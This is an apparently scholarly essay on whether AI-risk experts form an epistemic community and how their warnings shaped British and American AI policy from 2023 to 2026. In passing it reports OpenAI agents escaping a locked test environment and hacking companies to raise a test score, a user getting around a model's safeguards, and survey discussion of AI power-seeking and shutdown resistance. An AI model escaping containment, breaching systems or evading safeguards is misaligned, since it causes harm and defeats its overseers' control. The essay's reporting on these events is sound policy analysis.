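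An older survey, from 2022, covered researchers who publish on computational linguistics, but only 327 of the 6,323 people in its target group took part. Among respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

Newer data on ordinary AI researchers is scarce. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) used human answers from 2023 for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has a panel from spring 2026, but the panel's published findings concern how fast AI will advance. AI has changed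 so much since 2023 that researchers' views may have changed a lot too.

Kauk asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, and the middle 90% of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. An official who asks a chatbot about extinction could therefore get the impression of a consensus that human experts have never reached.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components. Two experts who both put the overall probability at 10% could disagree about every component, so more overall estimates would not show whether experts share a causal model. The paper notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked experts to estimate the components separately.

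Grace and colleagues did ask about some parts of the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a well-known concern that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% of their respondents thought this was at least a very important problem. They were more doubtful that AI systems would seek power. It was the only one of eleven traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance of appearing in advanced systems by 2043.

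*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that they can't. Many of the experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. This might be why they worry less, but people who find the arguments silly also have less reason to read about them.

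Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is firmly in the first camp. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01%, compared with 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that language models cannot plan or understand the physical world well enough to reach human level, and that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, as they did with jet engines. His point about planning now looks weak, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). His point about domination holds up better, since the agents were only trying to score higher on a test, but they did harm without any wish to dominate.

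Other experts have changed their positions. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Bengio admits that he played down such dangers for years because he loved his work, until ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. Among the critics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a list of shared conclusions in November 2025 with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Both sides agreed that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

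By 2026 the people who warn about AI did share one causal belief, that competition forces each developer to move faster than is safe. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that every frontier company spends too little on safety because of what it would lose by falling behind. Bengio describes a race that no country or company will leave first, and more than a thousand company employees also blamed competition that July. The belief points to a remedy, because only an agreement that binds all the competitors could relieve the pressure. It explains why companies would take a risk but does not show how large the risk is. The signatories of 2026 therefore meet the second criterion only in part, and those of 2023 fail it.

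### What would count as evidence

Ozone scientists could settle their disagreements by measuring chlorine in the stratosphere and comparing ozone levels with what their models predicted. Researchers who warn about extinction from AI have no comparable procedure, and this is Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to extinction forecasts. Forecasters have no past cases to count, since AI has never caused human extinction, and no tested theory from which to calculate a probability. Their estimates are therefore personal judgements expressed as numbers, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable a basis for policy. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and think that audits, monitoring and ordinary security can keep it under control.

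The forecasting tournament supports their doubts about the reliability of the numbers. Its organisers encouraged participants to persuade one another, yet the final estimates of the superforecasters and the AI specialists differed by a factor of about eight. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

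Experts have come closest to a shared standard on testing what AI systems can do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop work together when a model fails such tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities and 93% thought companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The sample is small, but hardly any other question about AI risk has produced such agreement. The escapes of 2026 also gave people who had been arguing about hypothetical systems some real failures to examine.

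The people who run these tests acknowledge a limit. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, points out that researchers can check whether a system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. The third criterion is therefore only half met, because experts increasingly agree on how to establish what a present system can do but have no agreed way to establish what a much more capable one would do, which is what the gravest warnings are about.

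### A smaller community within the larger one

The criteria might fit a smaller group better than the thousands who sign letters. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) quotes Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied AI safety's "epistemic culture", meaning the practices by which its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe. They followed these practices in online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Many of the people they describe came to AI through effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, or through longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these overlapping groups have become one coherent epistemic community.

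But their definition is looser than Haas's. Members must share values and ways of producing knowledge, but they need not agree on causes or on what governments should do. Frazier, a law professor, doubts that anyone can define the community precisely and compares it to a lump of Play-Doh shaped by whoever held it last.

Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (2025) applies epistemic community theory to the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish finds that the AI safety community acquired many attributes of an epistemic community, and blames great-power competition for its lack of lasting influence. The finding about attributes goes further than the evidence on causal beliefs allows, unless it refers only to the committed core, not to everyone who signed in 2023.

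Even the core disagrees on what the main danger is. Among the 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026, 73% wanted more effort to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On the danger that AI systems themselves might take over, opinion leaned slightly towards less effort. Those who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 tended to want more work on AI takeover, while those who expected this later tended to want less. One reader objected that the organisers had invited people from a single intellectual cluster, which accounted for perhaps 30% of the thinking on these risks. If so, the whole field is more divided than the survey suggests.

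None of this would have disqualified Adler's arms controllers, who had factions of their own. The core of AI safety does rather well by Cross's standard of cohesion, because its members read the same forums, attend the same conferences and often know one another. But this closeness also makes their agreement weaker evidence, since people who learned an argument from the same few essays have not confirmed it independently.

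### Experts or an interest group

Critics suspect that the warnings serve the people who issue them. A company head who says AI is powerful enough to end civilisation is also promoting the company's product, and strict rules may burden large developers less than their smaller rivals. Outside the companies, much of the money for AI safety work has come from a few donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has funded a large share. Sam Bankman-Fried was another major funder until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022, and his Future Fund supported research, media and new organisations.

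Frazier replies that the community is too varied for a single interest to explain its warnings. Its members come from many countries and disciplines, and some would lose a great deal if governments regulated AI strictly. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive for the companies. DuPont also stood to lose from regulation, until it saw the profit in substitutes. Its scientists were nonetheless right about the ozone layer. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence for or against it.

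Cases in which people's beliefs conflict with their interests are more informative. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff members still at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry might be racing towards catastrophe. Benton had left the same company two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. People who only wanted to promote their employer would not behave like this. Donors' money better explains which questions researchers study, and how so many of them came to know one another, than why Hinton and Bengio, who had long been famous, changed their minds.

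Ties to industry remain a problem for any claim to independent authority. Most of the people whom Haas placed in the ozone community worked for governments, universities or the United Nations. Many AI experts work for AI companies, and more are joining them. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed the 2023 statement as professors at Berkeley. By July 2026 Song was a vice president at Meta and Dragan at Google. Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw if proved wrong, but no finding has yet tested whether these experts would do so.

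### What they want governments to do

In 2023 AI researchers had no common policy even on how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. A year later, Frazier still thought the community's influence would depend on whether it could agree on a specific agenda.

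On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

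Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the letter, although Meta's leaders had not taken part in 2023. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and passes on a rough count of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. The great majority of employees had not signed, whether because they disagreed, were cautious or had not yet seen the letter.

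Seventy signatories in akrolsmir's copy added comments, which show how much disagreement the request could accommodate:

- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future, whereas Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. An anonymous colleague wanted an international effort with no ties to any one country.
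- Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation now, while Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the new tools would not be "expansive or excessive".
- Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving more effort into safety research, without reducing the pace of research and development.
- Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, offered the treaties that protected the ozone layer as a model.

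Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter's wording was too soft. He suspected that phrases such as "address emerging risks" would make readers think of hacking, while many signatories meant human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, arguing that a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatories and fewer important ones. Both are probably right. The 2023 statement had involved the same trade-off, although the employees at least agreed on something for a government to do.

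Their companies were divided on other policies. Shortly before the employees' letter, another group published a letter supporting AI models that anyone can download. Anthropic did not sign it. Instead, Amodei warned that criminals could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on competitors who copy a model by training on its output.

On 8 October 2026 Bengio opened a dispute about where experts should work by urging researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to releasing the next model. He rejected the claim that the United States must get ahead of China, and each company's claim that only it could be trusted to win the race. He conceded that people who stay have good reasons, including access to information and resources that outsiders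 lack. He also had an interest in researchers leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI and needs staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Some experts who warn about AI stay at the companies developing it to try to change these powerful institutions from within, a strategy Haas would recognise. Bengio objects that in AI the institutions change the experts instead. An epistemic community can survive this disagreement about means, but it leaves governments listening to people who want a slowdown while still working on the next model.

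Outside the companies, the experts' demands had grown much stronger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. This group had a clear policy, but the frontier companies were unlikely to accept it.

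A narrower proposal followed on 13 October 2026, when more than 400 members of the scientific community, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems. Riehl (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that developers would have to notify the body whenever a system broke containment, and that the public would eventually learn of every case. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed, said the drafters had first consulted people in both AI and computer security. This proposal comes closest to the common policy enterprise in Haas's definition, because it addresses a failure that had already happened and that both groups knew how to recognise. It would not settle how fast companies should build stronger systems. On that question, the experts could offer governments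 only a warning in 2023, and by the end of 2026 they had added several incompatible plans.

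## How the 2023 warnings reached heads of government

At the start of November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. This was five months after the extinction-risk statement, a one-sentence warning that proposed no policy. But Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the summit, appears to have decided on it before the statement came out, after talking to the heads of three AI companies. Independent scientists gained influence mainly afterwards, once his government began to hire them.

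### Before the statement

Some people in Downing Street had been worried for a while. James Phillips, a scientist whom Dominic Cummings brought in to advise the prime minister's office under Boris Johnson, recalls in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that his team often spoke to AI researchers at technology companies. Some of those researchers, he says, were frightened by systems they could not predict or control.

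Little of this showed in British policy. At the end of March 2023, the month the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in an open letter, the government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach and left AI to existing regulators. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after that letter. Until then, Tudorache said, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". He was defending a rival approach to regulation, but the dates fit his account.

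The White House did not take the gravest warnings seriously at first. Around the end of March, a Fox News reporter asked whether AI might mean that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). By early May, Vice President Kamala Harris was preparing to meet the heads of four AI companies. An official told reporters that the meeting would cover the risks of "current and near-term AI development" (White House, 2023, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*).

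In April the British government had also committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was meant to help Britain exploit the newest AI systems and make them safer. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design it. Both governments were therefore working on AI and talking to the companies before anyone published a statement about extinction.

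### The meeting of 24 May

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's official record, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The technology secretary, Chloe Smith, attended too, but the record mentions no independent scientist. It also describes Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion.

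Accounts conflict over who raised the danger. Sunak gave his in 2026 on *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, a podcast hosted by Brad Smith of Microsoft. He said the three men had come to tell him that AI was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He thought about it overnight and told his team the next day that they had to bring world leaders together. He called his meeting with the three men the "particular moment that led to the summit".

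TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) relies on two people with knowledge of the meeting, who remembered it the other way round. After a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks of AI and why they had signed a declaration comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. He then invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

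The dates in this version don't fit, because the Center for AI Safety did not publish the statement until six days later. Sunak may have seen it while the organisers were still collecting signatures, or the sources may have conflated two events. But Sunak's version isn't obviously more reliable. He told it three years afterwards, when he was an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic, and it makes him and the companies look far-sighted.

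Sunak's account matches what epistemic community theory expects, with people who had technical knowledge explaining a problem to a leader who had not yet made up his mind. TIME's sources, however, say he was already worried and already had a summit in mind. On both accounts, the people he heard from that day ran companies with a great deal to gain from his decisions. Both also have him settling on the summit before 30 May, so the published statement did not prompt it.

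### How Sunak and the White House answered the statement

Sunak quickly reposted the statement with the comment that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* describes broadcast interviews in which he tried to reassure the public and said that Britain could play a "leadership role". Jean-Pierre was more guarded and would not say whether President Biden believed that AI could lead to extinction, according to the newsletter item *AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first* (2023).

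Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before meeting Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cited the warning that "dozens of leading experts" had issued the week before. The supporting quotations, however, came from executives at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty. Officials also said that AI employed 50,000 people in Britain and that leaving the European Union allowed the country to act faster.

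Five days later Sunak opened London Tech Week. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported that he planned to present Britain as the "geographical home" of AI regulation and a possible base for a global regulator. Asked whether he believed in an existential risk, he began with jobs and misuse, then mentioned risks that "some would call existential" (The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). His answer suggests that the warnings had not fully persuaded him, although a prime minister has good reasons not to frighten people.

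### Scientists join the government

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, became chair of the Taskforce in June. He reported directly to the prime minister and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. When he became chair, the technology department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join.

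By 7 September he had recruited several of the people who had issued the warnings. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was now called, lists seven advisory board members. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, and Christiano had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. Three others were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The remaining two were a doctor and Clifford, who was also Sunak's representative for the summit.

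David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who had first proposed a one-sentence statement on extinction, was helping to plan the Taskforce's research. The Center for AI Safety had agreed to connect the Taskforce with other scientists before the summit, and at least one of the Center's former researchers had joined the Taskforce's staff. Within about three months of the public warning, people who had organised it were working with the government it was aimed at. This is the best evidence from 2023 for epistemic community theory, and for institutionalisation in particular.

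The Taskforce probably influenced Sunak's decision to set up a permanent institute for testing AI models. In September it argued that a neutral third party had to test the models, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". Sunak used the same phrase in October to justify the institute. The phrase is common in Britain, so the match proves little by itself, but the argument behind it was the Taskforce's reason for existing.

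However, ministers and officials chose these experts, who arrived after the government had created the Taskforce and announced the summit. Clifford was involved throughout. He helped design the Taskforce, sat on its board and led the summit negotiations. He is a good example of what Litfin, writing about ozone, calls a knowledge broker. His private papers would be more likely than anyone else's to show how the warnings reached Sunak.

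### From the leaked draft to the Bletchley Declaration

In October British officials circulated a draft communiqué to the governments they had invited to the AI Safety Summit. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) obtained a version dated 16 October and reported on it in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. A comparison of that draft with the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), shows what changed in negotiation.

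| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" of AI models | "the most significant capabilities" of AI models |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
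| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

The text kept the word "catastrophic", which is striking because both the United States and China signed it. It also used "alignment", a term that came from AI safety researchers. It left out their explanation of how control might be lost, which was that an AI system might itself seek power. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues found that this explanation was contentious even among AI researchers. Negotiators may have removed it for that reason, because some government objected, or to find wording that everybody could sign. Governments thus accepted that the danger might exist without accepting an account of its cause, so the theory's interpretation step was at best half complete.

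Sunak went further than the Declaration in his speech on AI on 26 October, quoting the extinction-risk statement in full. He called loss of control unlikely, admitted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he thought leaders had to act because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". The developers' warnings seem to have influenced him at least as much as any scientific argument.

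He was also selective about which experts to follow. After the summit, Britain's four national academies, including the Royal Society, said in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023) that governments must deal with immediate harms as well as existential risk. Critics had complained beforehand that the guest list was too narrow. According to ITPro Today, Harris's office helped get civil society figures invited, including the AI researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office.

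### Persuasion, or a role for Britain?

If experts persuaded Sunak, we would expect him to have changed his position after hearing them, adopted their reasons and made sacrifices he would otherwise have avoided. If he was instead looking for a role for Britain, we would expect him to have picked a subject that no other government had claimed, and stopped when action required sacrifices.

Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave direct evidence for the second motive. He told ITPro Today that Sunak focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. Domestic politics also gave Sunak a reason to focus on AI. He was unpopular and had to hold an election by January 2025. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reported that some of his staff thought he could score political wins on technology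 because he talked about it more fluently than other politicians.

The invitation to China is better evidence of conviction. Sunak says that leaving China out would have been the "path of least resistance", and that he consulted Biden and senior American officials before deciding to invite it. If AI could escape human control anywhere, excluding one of the two countries most able to build it would make no sense. But China's attendance also made the summit a much bigger event for its host.

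The record on regulation favours the sceptics. Sunak refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write laws for something they did not yet understand, and his AI minister said that no bill was planned for the next session of Parliament. Tudorache thought it made no sense to see a substantial risk and "do nothing about it". His criticism was unfair to the Taskforce, and it is defensible to learn about a technology before regulating it. But Sunak hadn't changed his mind two years later, when the government had tested many models. He told Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" because the companies were cooperating voluntarily.

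Comparing Britain with the United States also weakens the case that the warnings persuaded governments. Most of the prominent people issuing warnings worked in North America, and the White House had at least as much access to the companies as the British government did. Yet its officials concentrated on bias, jobs and national security, while Sunak talked about losing control of AI. The two countries' positions in the industry may help to explain why they responded differently to the same warnings. The United States had most of the leading companies and did not need a summit to make itself important in AI.

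The most likely explanation is that the warnings alarmed Sunak, that he also saw an opportunity for Britain, and that this opportunity determined how far he went. The best test would be the advice he received before 24 May. If officials were proposing a technology summit before anyone had convinced him of the danger, the experts would deserve less credit.

### Which parts needed the statement

Most of these initiatives would probably have existed without the extinction-risk statement. The £100 million for the Taskforce came in April, and by TIME's account the three companies promised early access to their models on 24 May. The G7 had already agreed to work together on AI, and Europe's legislation had been under way for years. The summit would probably have happened anyway too, since both accounts of the Downing Street meeting place the decision to hold it before the statement was published.

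The statement probably had more influence on the summit's subject. Sunak could cite hundreds of experts when he asked other governments to discuss catastrophe, and without them he would have had only the word of three businessmen. Particular phrases in the Declaration are harder to attribute to the statement, which did not mention control or alignment. The European Commission was also separately pressing for attention to loss of control. The Declaration's wording on these topics more plausibly came from the wider field of AI safety, including the researchers the Taskforce had hired.

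The testing institute can be traced most clearly to experts. Researchers at non-profits such as ARC Evals had been checking whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources before the government did anything similar, and the Taskforce brought them in as partners. Sunak's proposal for an international panel to report on the science of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, also gave scientists a formal role, and Bengio became the panel's chair. But neither idea required a government to believe that AI could cause human extinction, and one worried only about hackers would have wanted the same tests.

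### What the summit created

The Declaration created no legal duties. Its signatories resolved to cooperate, to develop their own policies and to meet again. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met the leading AI companies to discuss testing. China did not take part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reported that governments planned to invest in their own capacity to test models before and after release, and to share results where this was safe. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) noted that the details of the companies' promise of early access "were light".

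At the Bletchley summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own. A British official told Bloomberg that the United States had disclosed its plan months earlier (*Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety*, 2023), so the American institute was not first planned at the summit. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who announced it, also told the summit that "we will compete as nations".

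The British institute soon found that it could compel AI companies to do little. In the summer of 2023 officials had asked the companies for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Having the weights would allow far deeper inspection than typing questions into the system. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request, partly because most of their tests did not need the weights and partly because they could not risk antagonising the companies. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the tests, which would run on their computers, so that nobody could adjust a model to pass.

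The institute did well within these limits. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release, and had hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But it could not block a release, and it often did not disclose its findings or whether a company had fixed anything. Outsiders therefore had little way of knowing whether its tests made AI safer.

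The institute also outlasted the politicians who founded it. The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, shifting the emphasis to crime and national security. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access in 2026 to Anthropic's Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding flaws in software. When Andy Burnham became prime minister that July, he inherited a testing body with expertise that few governments could match, though it still depended on companies agreeing to take part.

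The American institute started with about a tenth of the British institute's budget, but it was closer to the companies and to the government that could regulate them. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test models before release, and in October Biden directed it to test new frontier models and work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. Donald Trump's election the next month put its future in doubt. In June 2025 his administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on American competitiveness and national security. The British institute had also dropped "safety" from its name by 2026.

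Governments held further summits in South Korea, France and India. But at the Paris summit in early 2025, neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration, and Sunak thought the meeting had moved away from the agenda he had set.

The events of 2023 reached the fourth rung on the ladder of influence, voluntary commitments. Credit for each rung is divided unequally among the people who issued the warnings. Company heads had the decisive access in May. Scientists deserve a larger share of the credit for the official language and for the institutions, especially the British one, which kept its experts through two changes of prime minister. The voluntary commitments depended on the companies, which had agreed to testing on terms they found acceptable and remained free to withdraw.

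## Whether the shocks of 2026 sent leaders to the experts

Haas expects leaders to respond to a shock by looking for someone who can explain it. AI companies produced two such shocks in 2026. In April Anthropic announced a model so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it to the public, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Leaders did look for advice, sometimes within days, but those in Washington went mainly to the companies that built the models and to security officials. The independent scientists behind the warnings of 2023 had their most prominent hearing at the United Nations, where the American government refused new international controls.

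### A model that Anthropic would not release

In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Mythos Preview found more hidden software flaws, and found them faster, than any existing tool or human team. The company therefore offered it only to a small group of vetted companies for defensive work, as *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

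On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of major banks to an urgent meeting. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to be sure the banks were defending their systems. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes the vice president's conference call with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other heads of technology companies. Around the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, met technology and cybersecurity companies and, separately, their trade associations.

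Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that by early May the administration was considering safety tests for new models. This was a reversal, because on his first day back in office Donald Trump had revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers to give the government the results of their own safety tests. Biden's order had contained many of the ideas that Trump's officials were now discussing. The new process might also resemble one that Britain was developing, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Experts whom the administration had not consulted may therefore have influenced it through their work for other governments.

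The timing supports Haas, although one of Axios' sources said officials had begun work on a testing framework before Mythos appeared. His theory also predicts that leaders will turn to people they had ignored, and in one respect they did. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic and had banned agencies from using its products. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took Bessent's worries about the banks seriously and helped reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But officials would have needed to talk to Anthropic whatever they thought of its views on AI risk, because it had the model.

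### The order that Trump nearly dropped

The administration's main response was an executive order, which Trump planned to sign on 21 May in front of the heads of leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already in the air. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made similar calls, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the order.

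The draft order was entirely voluntary. Companies could give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary system would turn into licensing, slow American companies and help China. An unnamed source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call* gave a blunter explanation, saying that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". If the source was right, support from people who warn about AI had become a reason to reject a policy.

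Trump signed a version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, has three main provisions on frontier models:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
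- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

Most of the remaining text is about defending government networks, banks, hospitals and utilities against hackers. The order does not mention AI systems acting outside human control. Officials had thus accepted that AI was dangerous, but they acted on the danger that their security agencies already handled.

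The order also gave the government's own AI experts little role. It put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. They only had to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre that began as the American AI Safety Institute. A letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that this centre had orders to stop publishing its findings. There was an argument for involving the NSA, because the centre's staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or advanced cybersecurity skills. But the Brennan Center points out that the administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

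On 12 June, ten days after the government disclaimed any power to license models, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic had to disable both for all its customers. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the government acted after Amazon told officials how a user could get around the safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) instead cites suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and agreed to strengthen Fable's safeguards, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

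This episode is awkward for a test of epistemic community theory. A government that disliked regulation had imposed a heavy burden on one of its own leading companies, which would suggest that its interests had changed. But it did not act on the advice of independent scientists in either account. Trump's officials were willing to restrict AI when they saw a familiar threat to national security, in this case from hackers and foreign access.

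### Company heads at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June and held a working lunch that was the first G7 session to include heads of AI companies, according to the G7 Research Group. The theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei attended, as they had Rishi Sunak's meeting in Downing Street three years earlier. The other guests named in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) also came from companies, including Meta, Mistral, Cohere and Salesforce.

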